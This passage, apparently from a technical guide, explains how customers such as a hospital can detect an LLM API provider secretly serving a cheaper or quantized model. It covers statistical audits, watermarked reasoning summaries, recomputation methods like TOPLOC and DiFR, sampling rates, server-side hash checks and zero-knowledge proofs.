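The result is zero if the two sources are the same, and it grows as answers from the same source become more alike than answers from different sources. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used this test on 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that didn't match those from the weights Meta had released.

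Cai and colleagues found that the test loses power when the provider substitutes only some of the answers, and the formula explains why. If a share $q$ of the answers comes from another model, then

$$\text{MMD}^2(P_{spec}, P_{mixed}) = q^2 \cdot \text{MMD}^2(P_{spec}, P_{alt}).$$

Replacing one answer in ten leaves 1% of the signal, so the hospital would need roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the replacement.

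### Picking a number 50 times

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses much shorter answers. Its audit asks a service to choose from a fixed set of letters, numbers or colours. Even when asked for a random choice, language models pick some options more often than others, and those options differ between models. The audit sends the suspect service five such questions, 50 times each, and compares the replies with 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted source, usually the official service.

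Suppose the official service picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies, and the suspect service picks it in 20 of 50. Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard comparison of counts, gives a p-value of about 0.005, so an honest service would produce a gap this large about once in 200 audits. The other four questions might show nothing unusual, with p-values of 0.5. Averaging all five would give 0.4 and hide the discrepancy. The researchers instead combine them with

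$$T = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\!\left(\pi\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p_j\right)\right), \qquad p = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan T.$$

The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number, so the one informative question dominates $T$. Here $T$ is about 12.7 and the combined p-value is 0.025, below the usual limit of 0.05, so the service fails the test.

The benchmark had 16 models, giving 240 combinations of a claimed model and a different one served in its place. For the four claimed models whose costs Miao and colleagues analysed, the audit was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost $0.003 to $0.048, on top of a one-time cost of $0.06 to $0.96 for the reference replies.

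However, none of the 240 combinations pairs a model with a quantized copy of itself, which is the substitution the hospital is worried about. The audit is also easy to recognise, because few customers ask for a random number 50 times, and the researchers acknowledge that a reseller could send these questions to the right model. They tested partial substitution only in simulations based on stored replies. A service running the right model can also fail the test if its system prompt or sampling settings change. The hospital would want to know about such a change, because its contract specifies those settings, but the test wouldn't identify the cause.

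An audit with ordinary prompts is harder to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The auditor runs the promised model on its own machine, generates many answers to the same prompt, scores every answer and finds where the service's answer ranks among them. If the service runs the promised model, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. The test detected substitution more often than MMD did with the same number of requests, and it performed better under partial substitution. However, it requires a copy of the weights, so customers can't use it on a model whose weights are secret.

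### Comparing probabilities instead of words

Some services return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It contains far more information than the token alone. Suppose the 16-bit model gives the word "penicillin" a probability of 62.0% at some point in a summary and the 8-bit model gives it 60.7%. An auditor who sees only words would need about 11,000 answers to distinguish the two rates with 80% reliability and a 5% false-alarm rate, but might need only a few tokens if the service also returned the probabilities, as long as the gap is larger than the normal variation between honest servers.

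Most services don't return these values, and a provider that does can choose which values to return. It could generate the answer with the 8-bit model, then run the 16-bit model once over the finished text to get the right log-probabilities. This costs the provider much less than generating the text with the 16-bit model, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

### A watermark in the reasoning summary

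Many hosted models reason in hidden text before they answer, and some services show the customer a short summary of that reasoning. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUMMARK, a system that watermarks the summary with a statistical pattern that only someone with a secret key can test for.

1. The auditor uses the key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for each approved model and limits how much the sets overlap.
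2. The auditor trains an adapter for each model that makes it favour its own set of words when it writes summaries. The adapter is off while the model writes the answer.
3. To check a summary $s$ of length $T$, the auditor counts the words from the claimed model's set, $C(s)$, and computes

$$Z(s) = \frac{C(s) - \mu(T)}{\sigma(T)},$$

where $\mu(T)$ and $\sigma(T)$ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries. A value far below zero means that another model probably wrote the summary.

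The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and set the threshold so that 1% of genuine summaries failed. SUMMARK then detected 99.9% of substituted summaries on mathematics, 100% on programming and 97.5% on general questions.

The SUMMARK paper doesn't count a change of number format as substitution, but tests it separately. SUMMARK flagged between 95.3% and 99.1% of summaries from an 8-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it flagged only 3.6% on programming and 44.5% on general questions. The results don't show how well SUMMARK would work on a model with 70 billion parameters.

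A provider could evade the watermark in several ways. Rewriting the summaries through another language lowered detection on mathematics to 79.0% on average and 57.4% in the worst case. A provider could also train a substitute to imitate genuine summaries, and the auditor accepted 62.9% of these forgeries in the worst case. The simplest way is to write the summary with the promised model and the answer with a cheaper one. Zhang and colleagues state that their test covers only the summary unless something else ties the answer to it.

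SUMMARK also needs the provider's cooperation, because the provider has to run the adapter without being able to copy it. The SUMMARK paper suggests that the auditor could host the adapter or supply it in a protected program. If that program ran inside a TEE, a provider with a forged attestation report could probably obtain the adapter as well.

### Why an honest rerun can give different words

A party that holds the weights can check an answer by repeating the computation. If computers did exact arithmetic, the same model with the same prompt, settings and random seed would always produce the same text. Real servers round after each step, so the order of the steps matters. In a standard 16-bit format, the next number after 2,048 is 2,050, and therefore

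$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

Inference engines usually keep running totals in a more precise format, so the discrepancies are much smaller than this. But each token depends on billions of additions, and their order can change with the type and number of GPUs, the software version and how many other customers' requests are in the batch.

When two words are almost tied, a tiny difference in their scores can change which one the model picks. One server might score "severe" just above "serious" and another just below. The two summaries then continue from different words and can have little text in common. Comparing them word for word would wrongly flag an honest provider.

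To avoid this, the verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's finished answer into its own copy of the model and calculates, at each position, what the model would have written next given the provider's text up to that point. A near-tie then affects only one position. This is also faster than writing a new summary.

### TOPLOC and DiFR

TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations, the intermediate values inside the model. As the provider's server generates text, it records a compressed form of the largest activations. The verifier recomputes these activations and accepts only small differences. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token summary. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. These results don't rule out rare false alarms, since even 1,000 honest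 answers without one would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%.

Checking activations alone leaves the same gap as checking log-probabilities. A provider could write the summary with the 8-bit model, run the 16-bit model once over the result and record genuine activations. The verifier therefore also has to check whether the summary's words came from the 16-bit model.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do so. An engine can make its random choice by adding a random number $g_i$ to the score $\ell_i$ of every possible token and taking the highest total. The seed determines all these random numbers, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce them. For the provider's token $y$, it calculates a gap such as

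$$d = \max_i\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\tau} + g_i\right) - \left(\frac{\ell_y}{\tau} + g_y\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. An honest server's token usually matches the verifier's choice, which makes the gap zero. In a near-tie the gap might be 0.01. A gap of 3 would be hard to explain as rounding, and a long run of small gaps would also be suspicious.

The provider needs no extra computation, because the tokens are the evidence. Within 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from the originals with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from a 4-bit model looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the original. A second version that compares compressed activations reached the same figure with two tokens. Rounding to 8 bits changes a model less than rounding to 4, so the hospital will probably need more text to detect it.

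The hospital's client should choose the seed and send it with each request. If the provider chose the seed, it could try many until one fit a substituted answer, although this would quickly become impractical as answers got longer. The verifier also needs the exact system prompt, tokenizer and settings.

### How many answers to recheck

The hospital doesn't have to recheck every summary. If a share $q$ of the answers is substituted and the hospital rechecks $n$ at random, the probability that it finds at least one is

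$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 1\%$ and $n = 300$, this is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%.

| Share of answers substituted | Random rechecks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | About 3 million |

If the provider substitutes a fraction $q$ of the answers, the number the hospital has to recheck grows in proportion to $1/q$, while the number the MMD test needs grows in proportion to $1/q^2$. If the provider substitutes a tenth as many, the hospital has to recheck ten times as many answers, but the MMD test would need 100 times as many.

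Rechecking summaries takes little compute if the model is open-weight. The hospital sends 3,000 requests a day, so 300 rechecks a month would cover one summary in 300. If each record and its summary total 4,300 tokens, running a 70-billion-parameter model over the whole sample takes about $1.8 \times 10^{17}$ operations, at about two operations per weight per token. Two H100s sustaining a combined $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second would finish in about six minutes, plus the time to load the weights. The hospital could rent the GPUs from a different company, as long as it trusted that company with the patient records.

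The 95% figure assumes the log is complete. The hospital's own client has a copy of everything it sent and received, so the hospital can sample from that instead of the provider's log. A regulator without a copy would have to rely on the methods for exposing missing receipts. The hospital must also choose the sample at random after the answers arrive, because a provider that knew which summaries would be rechecked could answer only those honestly. With a random sample, the provider also gains nothing by bunching its substitutions on busy days.

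The calculation also assumes that a recheck is always correct. If rechecks caught only 90% of substituted answers, the chance of finding at least one in 300 rechecks would fall slightly, to 93%. False alarms are a bigger problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 300 rechecks of an honest provider would produce three false alarms on average, the same as the expected number of real substitutions at $q = 1\%$. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the chance of any false alarm in 300 rechecks would be 3%.

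Sampling works well against a provider that cheats on many requests to save money, but it offers almost no protection against an administrator who alters a single patient's summary. If that summary is one of 90,000 in a month, 300 random rechecks have a one-in-300 chance of including it. The hospital could raise the odds by always rechecking the summaries that matter most, such as those for patients about to start a new drug.

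### Spot checks inside the server

A customer who can't rerun the model may use a service that inspects its own servers. One such service, Chutes, runs models on machines owned by anonymous strangers, whom it calls miners, so it can't assume they are honest. Its validator, the central program that supervises the miners, can request the SHA-256 digest of part of a miner's model files, read from a random position. The validator removes any miner who returns the wrong digest or doesn't respond.

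A random position prevents a miner from storing a few digests in advance and discarding the file. An 8-bit copy would fail almost any such check, since its bytes differ nearly everywhere. But the digest shows only that the miner can read the right file, although Chutes claims that the check makes it computationally infeasible to use different weights. A miner could keep all 140 GB on a cheap disk, or fetch the requested slice from another machine, while its GPU runs the 8-bit model.

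A check on the weights in GPU memory would be more useful, because a miner that had to keep both versions there would no longer save memory by using the 8-bit model. Chutes does test the GPU by timing a chain of matrix multiplications and checking samples of the result. This can show that a miner has the GPU it claims, but not what the GPU does afterwards.

A second check is meant to show that the stated model produced the answer. Chutes says its version of SGLang produces a verification hash for every token, tied to the model's name and exact revision on Hugging Face, and that this makes it impossible to pass off a cheaper model's output. The component that does this is closed source, as are those that check the file system and test the GPU.

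A hash can include a model's name without depending on its weights. If the hash were computed only from the name, the revision and the token, software running any model could produce it. If it depended on activations, the validator could recompute it much as in TOPLOC. The published description doesn't list the hash's inputs, so a customer has to take the claim on trust. Without a TEE, the code also runs on a computer the miner controls, so the miner can study the code or change its inputs.

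Chutes also offers a version that runs inside Intel TDX with Nvidia's confidential GPUs, where the miner can't alter the checking software as long as the hardware works as promised. But a miner with a stolen Intel key could run that software outside the TEE and answer the file checks from disk.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the weights or requiring the customer to rerun the model. The prover publishes a commitment to the weights, a short value that works like a digest. It then expresses the model's computation as a huge system of equations and produces a proof that the answer satisfies them for the committed weights. Anyone can check the proof, and its security depends on mathematical assumptions and the proof software, not on a chip maker's key.

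Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved an inference by a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kB. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reported 150 seconds per token for a version of Llama 3 on a single processor core. If *zkLLM*'s proving time grew in proportion to model size, a proof for the hospital's model would take about 80 minutes, while the GPU needs only seconds to write the summary.

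The provider could commit to every answer and later prove only a random sample, as TokenProv does for billing. Proving a sample of 300 answers at 80 minutes each would take about 17 days on one machine, or less than two days on ten. For an open-weight model, rerunning the sample takes six minutes and is clearly better. Proofs make more sense when the weights are secret, because outsiders can't rerun the model.

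These proof systems work with whole numbers, so the developer first has to convert the model's values to a fixed scale. The proof then applies to the converted model, whose answers can differ slightly from those of the 16-bit original. Either the provider would have to serve the converted model, or the customer would have to accept small differences between the two models' answers.

Like a digest, a commitment to secret weights is useful only if the developer or an auditor has confirmed which model it stands for. Otherwise the provider could commit to a small model and give a valid proof that it used that model.

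### What still works after a forged report

The checks compare as follows for a customer who suspects its provider.

| Check | Access needed | Cost | What it can detect | How a dishonest provider responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on text | The service, plus trusted reference answers or the weights | Cents for the cheapest audit | A different model on most requests | Recognises the test, or substitutes only a few answers |
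| SUMMARK | The summaries, a secret key and the provider's cooperation | Training an adapter for each model | Another model writing the summary | Rewrites summaries, or uses the right model only for them |
| Recomputation | The weights, prompt, seed and settings | One fast pass over each sampled answer | Changes to the model, number format or settings | Hides requests, or alters too few to appear in the sample |
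| File and token hashes | Software on the server | Small | The wrong file on disk | Keeps the right file and runs another |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A commitment and the provider's cooperation | Minutes to hours per answer | Any answer that the committed model didn't produce | Commits to the wrong model, or leaves an answer unproved |

Recomputation gives the hospital the best chance of catching a forged attestation report, because the 8-bit model's output won't match the 16-bit model's calculations. A zero-knowledge proof would also expose the forgery. Tests on the output text would probably catch a provider that used an entirely different model for every request, but they don't reliably detect an 8-bit copy. File hashes wouldn't help, since the provider can download the right file and still run the 8-bit copy.

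If the TEE is sound and the attestation report covers the weights and settings, some of these checks become unnecessary. The report already identifies the model the server loaded, so identity questions and fingerprint tests aren't needed for that. dm-verity checks every block as the server reads it, so hashing random file slices is redundant. A customer who trusts the chip maker doesn't need an 80-minute proof either.

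Recomputation is still useful on a sound TEE because it can find faults that attestation misses. Anthropic's servers were running approved code when a compiler bug made them drop the most likely token. A verifier that used a different compiler could have found tokens that the model should almost never have chosen. Recomputation could also reveal a bit that flipped in GPU memory after loading, if it changed the sampled answers enough. If the weights are secret, only the developer or an auditor it admits can run this check.
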